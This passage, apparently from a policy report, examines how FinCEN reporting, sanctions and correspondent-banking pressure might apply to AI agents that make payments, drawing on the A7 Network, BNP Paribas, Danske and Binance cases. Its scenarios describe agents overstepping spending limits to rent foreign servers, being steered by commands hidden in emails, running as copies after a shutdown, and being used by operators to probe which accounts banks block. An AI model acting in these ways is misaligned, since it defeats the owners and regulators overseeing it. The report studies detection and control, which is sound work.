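A bank doesn't have to follow that timetable. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), issued jointly with the federal bank regulators, says that a bank doesn't even have to review an account separately after reporting it, as long as its ordinary controls can detect further suspicious activity. A bank also doesn't have to record why it decided not to file a report.

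The reports go into a FinCEN database that 464 law-enforcement, regulatory and national security agencies can search. But according to the law firm Pillsbury, existing rules generally prohibit a bank from sharing the reports with its own staff outside the United States, so its London office might keep serving an operator without knowing that its New York office had reported it.

### How many reports do investigators use?

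FinCEN received 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, according to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) uses FinCEN data but gives a lower figure, 4.1 million, for the calendar year. Butler's *More SARs, not better ones* (2026) explains that the published counts leave out corrected reports and repeat reports on continuing activity, which add about 20 percent. Including them would raise 4.1 million to about 4.9 million, so their omission probably explains most of the gap.

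Nobody has a good measure of how many reports lead to anything. In the Bank Policy Institute's survey, the banks that kept track said law enforcement had followed up on a median of 4 percent of their reports. The House Financial Services Committee (2026) cited the same percentage alongside the 2025 total in a letter last June. The committee probably took it from the survey, which used 2017 data from banks that want to file fewer reports. The figure also misses some uses, because an investigator can read a report in the database without contacting the bank.

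Government surveys are more favorable. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, surveyed staff at six federal law-enforcement agencies, and more than 72 percent said they had used banks' reports in investigations (*Anti-Money Laundering*, 2020). In FinCEN's own 2025 survey, about 90 percent of the people who search the database said they found it valuable. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that this measures whether officials like having the data, not whether the data reduce crime.

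The survey may not even measure satisfaction well. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) found that only 2 to 10 percent of users answered FinCEN's surveys from 2018 to 2022, and that FinCEN hadn't checked whether those who answered were typical. FinCEN now warns readers about low response rates. Better data would have to come from the agencies that use the reports, but these agencies mostly don't record how they use them, according to a GAO finding quoted in ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022).

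In nearly 89 percent of the cases that criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) opened in fiscal 2025, the main suspect appeared in at least one report from a bank or other business, including routine reports of large cash transactions. But only 11.7 percent of the cases began with such a report, and roughly one in ten of all cases began with a suspicious-activity report. The reports seem to be much better at adding evidence about known suspects than at finding new ones, such as unlisted agents.

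A report about an unknown agent would also be one of about 13,000 that FinCEN receives each day. Banks have good reason to file when in doubt. Butler quotes Jim Richards, a former head of anti-money-laundering at Wells Fargo, as saying that nobody has ever got into trouble for filing too many. Richards expects AI to increase the volume as banks use it to prepare reports. Court (2026), in *Testimony of John Court*, made a similar complaint to Congress on behalf of the Bank Policy Institute. He singled out the rule that a bank must report a transaction if it can't identify a lawful purpose, which is the rule most likely to apply to an agent behaving strangely.

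### When the payments go through several banks

Suppose an agent spends 50 cents every ten seconds, or $4,320 a day. If one bank handles all the payments and treats them as related, they pass the $5,000 reporting threshold on the second day. If the operator spreads them evenly over ten banks, each bank sees only its own share of $432 a day, which takes nearly twelve days to reach the threshold.

Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets financial firms that register with FinCEN share information with one another to identify money laundering or terrorist activity. More than 7,200 firms had registered by fiscal 2025. About 4,500 of them were banks and other deposit-takers, according to FinCEN, and only 380 were money services businesses, the category that includes many cryptocurrency exchanges. Firms mentioned such sharing in about 65,000 suspicious-activity reports that year, or 1.4 percent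 of the total, though they may have shared information in other cases without mentioning it.

FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, told Congress in July 2026 that the agency had issued guidance on how firms can share information about fraud in real time (Gacki (2026)). Such sharing could help ten banks recognise an agent that was moving stolen money. It would help less with an agent that was spending its operator's lawful earnings on computing power, because the banks might have no reason to suspect money laundering or terrorism. They would also need a detail to compare, such as the operator's name or the account that received the payments.

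### Red flags and the border operation

FinCEN tells banks what to look for by publishing advisories, alerts and notices. These often include red flags, which are signs that a transaction may belong to a known scheme. Banks can turn the red flags into monitoring rules. FinCEN usually also asks banks to mark the resulting reports with a key term so that it can find them later. For example, in a November 2025 alert about money sent abroad by people without legal status in the United States, FinCEN asked firms to write "FIN-2025-Alert003" in a particular field of the form and in their description of the case, according to Orrick's *FinCEN issues alert on cross-border fund transfers for suspicious activity reports* (2025).

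FinCEN could issue a similar alert about AI agents. In November 2024, it published an alert about criminals using deepfakes (fake audio, video or images made with AI) against financial firms. But someone has to recognise a pattern of behaviour before FinCEN can describe it, so an alert is more likely to expose later agents that follow the pattern than the first one.

FinCEN can also search old reports for patterns that no single bank could see. In December 2025 it announced an operation against more than 100 money services businesses near the Mexican border. According to the US Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Announces Data-Driven Border Operation to Address Potential Money Laundering* (2025), FinCEN had reviewed 87,000 suspicious-activity reports and over a million reports of large cash transactions. It opened six investigations, referred dozens of businesses to the IRS for examination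 and sent more than 50 letters about compliance.

The operation targeted businesses that seemed to be breaking the anti-money-laundering rules, rather than the customers whose transactions appeared in the reports. A similar search might work for AI agents if FinCEN looked for exchanges or payment companies that kept appearing in reports about agents. An agent's operator can replace a wallet in seconds but may have trouble replacing an exchange that doesn't check its customers.

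However, FinCEN started with a region and a type of business. The Treasury also didn't say how many of the 100 businesses turned out to be innocent, so the operation shows that FinCEN can search a million records for targets, but not how accurately it chooses them.

### What would a report about an agent contain?

Suppose the Texas logistics company gives an agent its own bank account and tells it to book up to $2,000 of freight a day. One night the agent pays $9,000 to rent servers abroad. A useful suspicious-activity report on this payment would need four facts.

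| Item | In this example | Who would know it? |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The logistics company | Its bank |
| Agent identifier | The agent's account number, and its cryptographic key if it has one | The bank, if the company declared the agent |
| Instructions | Book freight, spend at most $2,000 a day | The company |
| Action that exceeded its authority | Renting $9,000 worth of servers | The bank sees the payment, but only the company can confirm that it was unauthorised |

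The bank could report the first item today. It might learn the second when the company opens the account, but it would have to ask for the other two. Because the bank is not allowed to reveal that it is preparing a report, it would have to present its request as an ordinary question about a payment. If the agent also handles the company's email, the agent might answer the question itself.

New payment systems could give the bank some of this information automatically. Mao and colleagues describe a proposal, the Agent Payments Protocol, in which agents exchange machine-readable statements of what a payment should achieve. A bank that received such a statement could compare it with the actual payment. No implementation of the proposal was widely used in early 2026.

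The same survey distinguishes four levels of autonomy, from an agent that only gives advice to one that manages money without anyone approving each transaction. Banks could include the agent's level in their reports, so investigators would know whether to look for a person who approved the payment.

FinCEN could do this without a new form by publishing a key term for agents and listing the four facts it wanted in the description. The term could cover a single operator or agent. FinCEN gave banks a special term for reports about ten Mexican gambling businesses, according to a law firm's account on Mondaq. Without a term, most reports about agents would probably end up under "other suspicious activity", which firms ticked on 3.2 million reports in fiscal 2025.

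### Telling a dangerous agent from a busy one

Banks set their monitoring thresholds to fit human behaviour, and a harmless agent may exceed them constantly. *Your money, their agent*, by the consulting firm KPMG, lists nine red flags for agents, including bursts of tiny payments around the clock, a new account that immediately becomes very active, and money that circulates between agents for no clear reason. The first two also describe an honest new agent that buys data from hundreds of websites. KPMG tells banks to distinguish "healthy automation" from payments split up to stay under a limit, but it doesn't test a way of doing so.

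If a bank knew that software controlled an account, it could compare the agent's behaviour with that agent's past behaviour instead of a person's. The bank might then ignore the agent's speed and notice that the agent had started paying a new kind of seller, or that somebody was using its credentials from an unfamiliar country. This would work best for an agent that behaved well at first and then changed. It would work less well if an operator used the agent for crime from the first day, because the crime would be part of the agent's normal pattern.

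The reporting rule creates a similar difficulty. Banks don't have to report odd payments that have a reasonable explanation, and "the customer now uses an AI agent" will often be one. That explanation will also be true of customers whose agents are dangerous. But if banks refused to accept it, they would have to investigate a huge number of harmless customers, and most of the alerts would be false, as in payment screening. The investigations would also be expensive. Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report* says the Bank Policy Institute found that banks spend an average of 21.41 hours on each report they file, while FinCEN had estimated 1.98.

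Agents can help investigators by leaving much fuller records than people do. When a bookkeeper makes a strange payment, investigators may have only a bank statement and the bookkeeper's explanation, whereas an agent's logs can show its instructions, what it read before paying and which tools it used. Three of KPMG's red flags depend partly on such records. One is an action that breaks the agent's rules soon after it has read an untrusted email or website, which may mean that someone hid commands in the text. The logs could also clear harmless agents by showing that a thousand small payments all belonged to one approved task.

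Banks seldom have these logs, though, because the operator, the AI developer or a cloud company usually holds them. FinCEN's list of businesses that must file suspicious-activity reports includes banks, casinos, insurers and brokers, but not AI developers or cloud companies. An operator may be glad to hand over the logs if its agent has gone wrong, but will probably delete them if it told the agent to steal. The most promising case is therefore a bank's own agent, because the bank has both the logs and a duty to report.

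### Reports that come too late to stop a payment

Reports can still help people who investigate AI incidents months afterwards. FinCEN has used them this way for ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. From more than 7,000 reports about incidents from 2022 to 2024, it found that victims had paid about $1.1 billion in 2023 and $734 million in 2024, according to American Banker's *Banks paid $370M in ransoms to cybercriminals in 2024*. FinCEN also traced $395.3 million to a single group, ALPHV. A similar study of agents could show whether a few operators caused most of the incidents and which companies kept selling them computing power.

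In an individual investigation, the reports could show whether an operator had paid for servers at a second cloud company before the first one shut down the operator's agent. Investigators would then know where to look for copies of the agent. They might also find other customers who had paid the same seller, or enough evidence for OFAC to list the operator. Teams in 94 federal court districts already meet regularly to read reports and pass leads to the right agency, according to the IRS.

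Those teams consist of law-enforcement officers. METR and Redwood Research, whose staff investigated the Hugging Face attack, are private organisations and could not search FinCEN's database. A government body that investigated AI incidents would need its own access or a partner agency with access. It might also find nothing about a payment that a bank had reviewed and cleared, since the bank doesn't have to record its reasons.

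Reports about payments would probably have added little about the Hugging Face attack, since the agents bought nothing. But firms can also report cyberattacks, and they marked about 74,000 reports as cyber events in fiscal 2025. If agents did get into banks, as Arizona's attorney general alleges, the banks may already have filed reports that the public can't see.

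## How does pressure on correspondent banks reach payments abroad?

An operator can keep its AI agent's money at a foreign bank, which usually has no duty to follow American sanctions or report to FinCEN. But to make payments in dollars, the bank normally needs a correspondent account in the United States, which the Treasury can order American banks to close. A bank that loses all its US correspondent accounts loses most of its dollar business. Many foreign banks therefore obey American rules that don't legally bind them.

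Suppose the Vietnamese manufacturer's bank earns $20,000 a year from a customer that OFAC has listed, and $50 million a year from dollar payments for everyone else. If keeping the customer creates a one in a thousand chance of losing a year of that dollar income, the expected loss is $50,000, so the bank does better to drop the customer.

### Special measures and secondary sanctions

The Treasury can give orders to American banks or threaten the foreign bank directly. It usually gives the orders under section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act. It must first find that a foreign bank, a country, a type of account or a class of transactions is "of primary money laundering concern". FinCEN can then impose any of five special measures. Four of them require American firms to keep records or report information, according to a notice in the Federal Register. The fifth bans or restricts correspondent accounts.

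Section 9714 of the Combating Russian Money Laundering Act goes further and lets FinCEN ban the transfers themselves. But the money-laundering concern must be "in connection with Russian illicit finance", according to FinCEN's *Imposition of Special Measure Prohibiting the Transmittal of Funds Involving PM2BTC* (2024). FinCEN has used this power against two cryptocurrency exchanges, Bitzlato in 2023 and PM2BTC in 2024. It can impose the ban by order, without a public comment period. The PM2BTC order took effect immediately, according to Mondo Visione's *US Treasury Takes Coordinated Actions Against Illicit Russian Virtual Currency Exchanges*.

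Secondary sanctions threaten foreigners with penalties for dealing with a listed party, even if the deal has no connection with the United States. A foreign bank that ignores the threat may be listed itself or lose its correspondent accounts. In August 2026 the Treasury began a campaign against Iran called Operation Economic Outcast. According to Legal 500's *Treasury Conducting “Operation Economic Outcast” To Financially Isolate Iran* (2026), OFAC can now sanction people who operate in five more sectors of Iran's economy, including technology and digital assets. It can also sanction people anywhere who knowingly make certain significant deals connected with those sectors. Eleven days after the campaign began, OFAC listed Golden Global Bank, a Turkish investment bank that had allegedly moved tens of millions of dollars for Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Other firms had 15 days to wind down their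 business with it.

American banks face strict liability, but a foreign bank threatened with secondary sanctions for "knowingly" handling a payment could reply that it had no way to tell that a listed AI agent was using a customer's account. American officials could weaken that defence by telling the bank which account the agent was using.

### Banco Delta Asia and ABLV

In September 2005 the US Treasury proposed to ban American banks from holding correspondent accounts for Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau. It alleged that the bank had helped North Korea launder money and circulate counterfeit dollars. Depositors withdrew about a third of the bank's deposits within days. Macau's government took over the bank's management and froze about $25 million in accounts linked to North Korea. North Korea then stayed away from talks on its nuclear programme for about a year.

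The ban became final in March 2007. By then the United States wanted North Korea to get the money back so that the talks could progress, but commercial banks were afraid to handle it. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York had to send it through Russia's central bank that June. FinCEN did not lift the ban until 2020.

ABLV, one of Latvia's largest banks, collapsed even faster. On 13 February 2018 FinCEN proposed to bar US banks from keeping correspondent accounts for it, alleging that it had laundered money for clients including people connected with North Korea's weapons programme. Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and the bank could no longer get dollars. The European Central Bank declared on 23 February that ABLV was failing or likely to fail, and three days later ABLV's shareholders voted to wind it up.

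In both cases, most of the damage came from FinCEN's proposal, before the agency had considered any comments. Special measures therefore work quickly once FinCEN announces them, but they are hard to use gently. A bank could collapse because one customer ran a dangerous agent, and its other customers would suffer. The operator might lose little if it had already moved its money elsewhere.

FinCEN has sometimes given banks more time to comply with its orders. In June 2025 it ordered American firms to stop transfers with three Mexican financial institutions that it accused of laundering money for opioid traffickers. It then postponed the effective date twice, from 21 July to 20 October (Trew 2025, *FinCEN's fentanyl orders*). Mexico's bank regulator appointed people to important management positions at the institutions.

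### The proposal against Banque Misr UAE

On 28 August 2026 FinCEN proposed a section 311 measure against Banque Misr UAE, the Emirati arm of an Egyptian bank. The bank has five branches and three correspondent relationships with American institutions. According to National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes to Designate Banque Misr UAE as a Primary Money Laundering*, FinCEN estimates that the bank processed about $1.8 billion between 2024 and 2026 for 103 companies involved in Iranian "shadow banking", in which companies outside Iran make payments for Iranian firms that banks would refuse if the firms made them directly.

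If FinCEN finalises the rule, American banks will have to close any correspondent accounts they hold for Banque Misr UAE. They will also have to take reasonable steps to stop it from using another foreign bank's account. Without this second duty, Banque Misr UAE could ask a bank in Jordan, for example, to make its dollar payments. FinCEN expects the rule to cost American banks little, because most would only have to add one name to their screening software.

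FinCEN also estimates that about $9 billion of possible Iranian shadow banking passed through US correspondent accounts in 2024. American banks presumably screened many of those payments and found no listed name. FinCEN responds by threatening the foreign bank, which knows its customers better than the American bank does. That should also work against an AI agent if the foreign bank can identify the agent's operator.

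The Emirati and Egyptian central banks were reportedly coordinating over the proposal. The comment period closed on 1 October, and on 6 November Legal 500 still described it as a proposed rule.

### How the A7 Network pays foreign suppliers

On 1 October 2026 the Treasury acted against the A7 Network, which makes foreign payments for Russian companies under sanctions. Ilan Shor founded the network in 2024 with Promsvyazbank, a Russian state bank also under sanctions. Shor is a fugitive whom a Moldovan court sentenced to 15 years in prison for bank fraud. A7 pays through the bank accounts of hundreds of companies, which FinCEN calls "sub-agents", a term unrelated to AI agents.

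Suppose a Moscow importer owes money to a Chinese factory. The importer gives A7 the factory's details and the trade documents, and pays A7 inside Russia. Some of this money is cash, which A7 moves in numbered bags from a Moscow market, according to Ynet's *Israeli-born oligarch behind Russia's $14 billion sanctions-evading cash network linked to Iran* (2026), which reports on an investigation by a consortium of journalists. A7 then picks a sub-agent, perhaps a trading company in Hong Kong, to appear as the buyer on the invoice. The sub-agent pays the factory from its own account, through SWIFT and correspondent banks.

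The importer's roubles never have to leave Russia, because A7 has built up pools of money abroad. Britain's National Crime Agency explained in an alert that once this money is in the banking system, it has no visible link to Russia. A bank in New York therefore sees a payment from a Hong Kong company to a Chinese one.

By June 2026 the sub-agents had accounts at about 435 financial institutions in at least 83 countries, according to National Law Review. FinCEN says they processed more than $17 billion between January 2025 and June 2026. PJ Media's *U.S. Targets A7 Network Over Alleged Role in Iran Sanctions Evasion* (2026) points out that this total covers all their business and that FinCEN did not find that the whole amount went to Iran. Large banks were among those that missed the scheme. Zaikova's *The US imposes sanctions on Russian financial network A7* reports that the Financial Times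 found A7 had moved over $6.9 billion through international banks such as Citigroup and Standard Chartered.

### FinCEN's list of sub-agents

The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, had listed some of the network's companies in August 2025, and it has now designated the whole network as a transnational criminal organisation. The designation took effect immediately and covers transactions by sub-agents acting for A7. At the same time, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, FinCEN, published an alert with red flags for banks, such as invoices altered with AI, stray Cyrillic letters in English documents and two internet domains that sub-agents use.

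The third step was a proposed rule under section 9714. FinCEN found that transactions involving any non-US company that A7 controls form a class of primary money-laundering concern. The rule would ban American financial firms from making transfers that involve identified sub-agents, or the accounts and cryptocurrency addresses they administer. FinCEN would send firms the identifying details through a secure website, the FI-Portal, according to Legal 500's *When Sanctions Evasion Becomes An AML Problem* (2026). Firms would also have to investigate according to risk, give notifications and keep records, but they would have no new duty to report transactions to FinCEN.

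Banks would learn from FinCEN's list, but not from OFAC's designation, that the Hong Kong trading company works for A7. A bank already breaks sanctions law if it handles A7's property through an unnamed sub-agent, but without the list it may not know it is doing so.

Comments on the proposed rule closed on 4 November, and no final rule was known by the end of that month. Legal 500's article, dated 27 November, still described the rule as proposed, but its status information was current only as of 12 October. A7 denies working with Iran or terrorist organisations and said on 2 October that its payment services were continuing without interruption.

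### Could FinCEN list AI agents in the same way?

The A7 proposal is the closest existing model for a list of AI agents, because it covers whatever the network controls. OFAC's 50 percent rule depends on ownership, and control alone doesn't bring a company under it. A7 has formed or bought some of its sub-agents but only works with others, so an ownership test could miss many of them. It could also miss an AI agent that an operator runs through a freelancer's account. The freelancer might take a fee and not ask how the account is used. The operator would then decide what the agent buys without owning the account.

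FinCEN could also update the list quickly, adding a newly discovered sub-agent without a separate finding because the original finding covers the whole class. A measure against a named firm is less flexible. To extend its ban on Huione Group, a Cambodian financial business, to another company, H-Pay Service, FinCEN had to propose an amendment and invite comments for about a month. FinCEN's *Definition of Huione Group a Financial Institution Operating Outside the United States* (2026) would also add the term "successor entity" to the rule. A rule for AI agents would need a similar term to cover an agent that takes over a listed agent's instructions and money under a new identifier.

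Suppose FinCEN has made a finding against a foreign operator with 20 front companies and 200 wallets. Under the A7 model, FinCEN could send banks the 220 identifiers and add more each week. Investigators would have to show that the operator controlled each company and wallet. For A7, shared internet domains are one clue to common control. For AI agents, the clue might be a wallet that funds all the others, or a single cloud account that runs the agents.

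A weekly update would work well against the 20 companies, because each replacement company would have to pass a bank's know-your-customer checks, but poorly against the wallets, which an agent can replace in seconds.

Sending the list privately doesn't immediately alert the target to move its money, as publishing it would. But the secrecy may not last long, because an operator could have its agent send one dollar from each account every hour and stop using any account whose payment a bank rejected. The portal would also be less useful to foreign banks than OFAC's public list. A bank in Dubai could use the portal's list to check its own customers only if an American bank or official passed the details on.

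A transfer ban also leaves the money with the operator. FinCEN's orders against the Mexican institutions required American firms to reject transfers but not to freeze any money, as Mondaq's *FinCEN Uses The FEND Off Fentanyl Act For First Time* explains. A7's money is subject to blocking because OFAC has also designated the network. For an AI agent, FinCEN's list would likewise work best if OFAC also designated the operator.

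### The need for a Russian connection

FinCEN could not use section 9714 against most AI agents, because the law requires a connection with Russian illicit finance. An agent that laundered stolen money for a Russian gang might meet that requirement.

Section 311 has no such requirement and can also cover a class of transactions. FinCEN used it this way in November 2025. Its *Proposal of Special Measure Regarding Transactions Involving Ten Mexican Gambling Establishments* (2025) would bar American banks from keeping a correspondent account for a foreign bank that uses the account to process those transactions. FinCEN could do the same for transactions by a foreign operator's AI agents, which would give foreign banks a strong reason to refuse the operator's business.

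Section 311 is a cruder tool than the A7 rule because it lets FinCEN close the account that carries a forbidden payment but not ban the payment itself. It also requires a foreign connection and a money-laundering concern. The Texas logistics company's agent would normally lack the foreign connection. A foreign agent that rented servers with its operator's lawful earnings might not be laundering money, however dangerous its work on those servers was.

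FinCEN could start with the milder special measures and require American firms to record and report payments that involve a certain class of foreign agents. This would show how common such payments are before any ban, but banks would still need a way to recognise the agents.

Congress could also pass a law for AI agents similar to the FEND Off Fentanyl Act. That act, passed in April 2024, lets the Treasury ban transfers with foreign institutions involved in laundering opioid money. FinCEN first used this power 14 months later, against the Mexican institutions. A simple copy of the act would not cover domestic agents or those that launder nothing, so Congress would have to base the new power on the harm an agent does.

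### When the host country refuses to cooperate

Pressure on a foreign bank works best when that bank's own government joins in. Macau and the European Central Bank acted within days. Kyrgyzstan, where A7 had important intermediaries, has also cooperated. The state trading company that A7 had used to move money abroad went into liquidation in February 2026. By 20 October, 52 companies had stopped operating, another 57 were in forced liquidation, and state banks had closed more than 240 accounts, according to Deschide.md's *Kârgâzstanul ia măsuri împotriva rețelei A7 a lui Ilan Șor*. These figures cover the country's whole campaign against sanctions evasion, and officials didn't say how many of the companies had worked for A7. The official in charge warned that the same business could reappear under new names.

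Russia has no such wish to help, and its banks have less to lose because many are already under sanctions. China is a harder case. Its banks still need dollars, but they are too important for the United States to cut off lightly. The Wall Street Journal studied about 3,500 A7 transactions from late 2024 to mid-2025 and found that Zhejiang Chouzhou Commercial Bank received payments more often than any other Chinese bank. The United States has not sanctioned it. According to The Insider's *Китайский банк чаще других фигурировал в платежах российской A7*, former American officials explained that they found it hard to establish whether the bank knew where the money came from, and that they feared a dispute with Beijing and damage to China's financial system.

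The bank says that it obeys the law and that it stopped working directly with Russian customers after the United States tightened its sanctions in late 2023. In February 2024 it did tell Russian and Belarusian customers that it would no longer handle their payments. So the threat seems to have changed the bank's behaviour without any penalty being imposed. But payments for Russian buyers kept arriving through intermediaries, and the bank may not have recognised them.

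An AI agent with a Chinese operator could pose the same problem. The operator might use a bank that the US government was unwilling to punish, and an intermediary could make the agent's payments look like ordinary trade. China has also expanded its measures against foreign sanctions, according to Faegre Drinker's *The Intel Report Quarterly National Security Briefing 2026 Q2* (2026). Chinese law can penalise firms for enforcing foreign restrictions on Chinese companies, so a bank might be punished in one country for obeying the other's law. American officials would probably have to persuade the Chinese government that the agent also endangered China.

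### Do these measures push payments out of the dollar?

Each bank that the Treasury cuts off gives other banks and governments a reason to find ways of paying that the Treasury can't reach. A7 exists partly for this reason. Its founders built it after sanctions had shut many Russian firms out of normal banking. A7's rouble-pegged stablecoin, A7A5, helped customers of Garantex, a Russian exchange, regain access to their money after police disrupted the exchange.

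A7 claims to have handled a total of about $91.5 billion by January 2026, which Shafaq News' *US targets A7 network over Iran sanctions evasion* puts at roughly 13 percent of Russia's foreign trade in 2025. FinCEN's $17 billion figure for the sub-agents is less than a fifth of A7's total, although it covers a longer period. A7 may be exaggerating to attract customers, or much of its business may take place where American investigators can't see it, which would mean that large sums had moved beyond the Treasury's reach.

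Even so, A7 has needed the international banking system. It opened accounts at hundreds of banks because foreign suppliers want ordinary money. On 13 October, less than two weeks after the American action, Shor announced A7 International, a service advertised as offering SWIFT transfers to more than 100 jurisdictions for a 0.3 percent fee (PRO TV Chișinău's *În pofida sancțiunilor, rețeaua A7 asociată oligarhului fugar, Ilan Șor, își extinde* (2026)). Customers pay in USDT, which Tether can freeze. The announcement suggests that A7's customers still want dollars and SWIFT, though it doesn't prove that the service works.

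Switching to another major currency might not help, since Britain and the European Union have also sanctioned A7. The yuan is a better option for someone whose suppliers are in China, which runs its own network for yuan payments. An AI agent that only wants computing power could also do without dollars more easily than Russia's importers, who need thousands of suppliers to accept their money.

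## Where have sanctions and money-laundering controls leaked?

The A7 Network gets money past these controls by paying through companies that aren't on any sanctions list. In other cases, one bank hid its customers from the banks that screened its payments, and another failed to check who its customers were. A cryptocurrency exchange grew much faster than its anti-money-laundering checks, and a sanctioned exchange reopened under a new name. AI agents would worsen some of these failures but have little effect on others.

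### BNP Paribas: names missing from payments

Screening fails if somebody leaves the listed party's name out of the payment. The French bank BNP Paribas did this for years. OFAC's *Enforcement Information for June 30, 2014* (2014) describes how several of the bank's branches and business lines systematically omitted or obscured the role of sanctioned parties when they sent messages to American banks, which could screen only the names they received.

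BNP admitted that from 2004 to 2012 it knowingly moved over $8.8 billion through the American financial system for parties in Sudan, Iran and Cuba. About $6.4 billion of this was for Sudanese parties between July 2006 and June 2007. In March 2007 a senior compliance officer reminded colleagues that some of the Sudanese banks they served played a central part in supporting a government that had hosted Osama bin Laden. BNP continued its Iranian business into 2012, nearly two years after it had begun an internal investigation and promised to cooperate with the authorities.

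OFAC counted 3,897 apparent violations by BNP Paribas, which carried a maximum civil penalty of about $19.3 billion, and settled for $963.6 million as part of a wider agreement. In May 2015 a federal judge ordered the bank to forfeit $8.83 billion and pay a $140 million fine, a total roughly equal to the amount it had admitted moving. BNP was the first financial institution to be convicted and sentenced for breaking American sanctions, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Sentenced for Conspiring to Violate the International Emergency Economic Powers*. It also had to part with 13 employees and stop clearing dollars for a year in the business lines most involved.

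BNP Paribas still faces private claims. In October 2025 a New York jury ordered it to pay more than $20 million to three Sudanese plaintiffs, and the bank has appealed, as dpa-AFX's *BNP Paribas Appeals Sudan Litigation* (2026) reports.

### Danske Bank Estonia: a branch that did not look

Danske Bank, the largest bank in Denmark, acquired its Estonian business in 2007 when it bought a Finnish bank. The business had several thousand customers who lived outside Estonia, many of them from Russia and other former Soviet countries. From 2007 to 2015, about 10,000 such customers moved roughly €200 billion through the branch, according to Bruun & Hjejle's *Report on the Non-Resident Portfolio at Danske Bank's Estonian branch* (2018). Bruun & Hjejle, a law firm, led the investigation for Danske's board, so it wasn't fully independent, but its findings were harsh.

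Danske's Estonian branch had its own computer system, and many of its records were in Estonian or Russian, so headquarters in Copenhagen couldn't monitor its customers and transactions as it did elsewhere in the group. In 2008 Danske dropped a plan to move the branch onto the group's system because it would cost too much. Branch staff screened customers and payments mostly by hand, knew too little about who owned the customers' companies, and failed to respond to suspicious transactions.

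Danske had early warnings. In 2007, Estonia's financial supervisor published a critical inspection report, and Russia's central bank passed on a warning about possible tax evasion and money laundering worth "billions of rubles monthly". Danske's management recognised the problem only in early 2014, after a whistleblower and the bank's internal auditors had raised it. The last accounts closed two years later.

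The branch filed suspicious-activity reports on only 653 of the 10,000 customers. When investigators later examined about 6,200 customers, starting with those who showed the most warning signs, they considered the vast majority suspicious. So the branch had probably reported only about a tenth of the customers it should have. Some staff may have been helping the customers. Danske reported 42 employees and agents to the Estonian authorities over suspicious activity, though Bruun & Hjejle couldn't say how much criminal collusion there was.

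About $160 billion from customers of a Danske Bank branch passed through banks in the United States. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Danske Bank Pleads Guilty to Fraud on U.S. Banks*, those banks had asked about the branch's customers and controls before opening or keeping its dollar accounts, and Danske lied to them. Pressure on correspondent banks therefore works only if the foreign bank knows its customers and tells the truth about them.

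Estonia's supervisor ordered Danske out of the country in February 2019. In December 2022 Danske pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiracy to commit bank fraud and agreed to forfeit $2.059 billion, part of which it could cover with payments to other authorities. The forfeiture was about 1.3 percent of the Danske money that went through American banks. The figure for BNP was about 100 percent, but the two aren't really comparable because nobody has established how much of the Danske money was criminal.

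### Binance: a platform that outgrew its controls

Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange founded in 2017, became the world's largest within about a year. Until August 2021, many customers could open an account with only an email address. Binance's software automatically matched buyers with sellers, including American customers with people in Iran and other places under sanctions. OFAC counted about 1.67 million of these trades between 2017 and 2022, worth about $706 million.

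The average trade was therefore only about $420, and nobody at Binance had to approve a trade or know that it had happened. FinCEN found that Binance had failed to report more than 100,000 suspicious transactions and had never filed a suspicious-activity report with it.

In November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty to American criminal charges and agreed to pay about $4.3 billion. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, resigned as chief executive, pleaded guilty to failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering programme, and served four months in prison. President Trump pardoned him in October 2025.

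Binance had a commercial reason to neglect its checks while it was growing. Every document an exchange asks for makes some customers give up or go to a rival. A big penalty years later may not outweigh the advantage of becoming the largest exchange.

### Garantex: a listed exchange with a new name

OFAC listed the Russian exchange Garantex in April 2022, but Garantex stayed open for almost three more years. American prosecutors say it had processed at least $96 billion in cryptocurrency since April 2019, a total that includes lawful trades and three years of business before the listing. In March 2025 American, German and Finnish authorities seized its websites and servers. They froze more than $26 million, and the United States charged two Garantex administrators.

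A new exchange called Grinex soon took over Garantex's customers. OFAC listed Grinex in August 2025, alleging that Garantex employees had created it to evade the sanctions and that it had already handled billions of dollars. For about five months before that, the sanctions list included Garantex but not the exchange that had replaced it.

Garantex never agreed to a settlement, so its penalty consists of $26 million in frozen money, the loss of its websites and the charges against its administrators. The frozen money is less than 0.03 percent of everything the exchange had processed.

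An exchange like this can survive because some countries let it operate. GAO's *Economic Sanctions* (2023) warns that countries apply the global standards for cryptocurrency unevenly, and that people under sanctions may convert their coins where the rules are weak. GAO also found factors that limit this risk, including that investigators can trace payments on public ledgers and that few sellers accept cryptocurrency directly. The last factor would weaken if agents paid websites in stablecoins.

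### How much criminal money do the controls catch?

The best-known estimate, published by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime in 2011, is that authorities seized or froze less than 1 percent of the criminal money laundered through the financial system, and probably about 0.2 percent. Europol, the EU's police agency, later estimated that EU authorities froze or seized 2.2 percent of criminal proceeds from 2010 to 2014. Courts ultimately confiscated about half of that.

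Both estimates divide money authorities recorded by money criminals tried to hide. The UN put the total laundered in 2009 at about $1.6 trillion, or 2.7 percent of the world economy, with a range of 2.1 to 4 percent. Seizure records were also incomplete. Europol's figure depends on an estimate that illegal markets in the EU earned about €110 billion a year. If the true total was half that, the share frozen would double to 4.4 percent.

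The Danske case shows how hard it is to measure the total amount of laundered money. About 70 people worked full-time on the investigation, with access to the bank's records of 9.5 million payments, but they produced no accurate estimate of how much of the €200 billion was suspicious. Danske Bank says nobody could have checked every suspicious customer's transactions within a reasonable time. The UN and Europol had to estimate the total across all banks and crimes, including the many crimes that nobody reports.

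The estimates also leave out much of what the controls are supposed to do. When a bank turns a launderer away, or its checks deter one from applying, no money is seized. The FBI's recall process froze 58 percent of the money in the cases it took on in 2025, but a victim had already identified each of those transfers. Authorities seem to catch a large share of the money when somebody can identify it quickly and a very small share otherwise.

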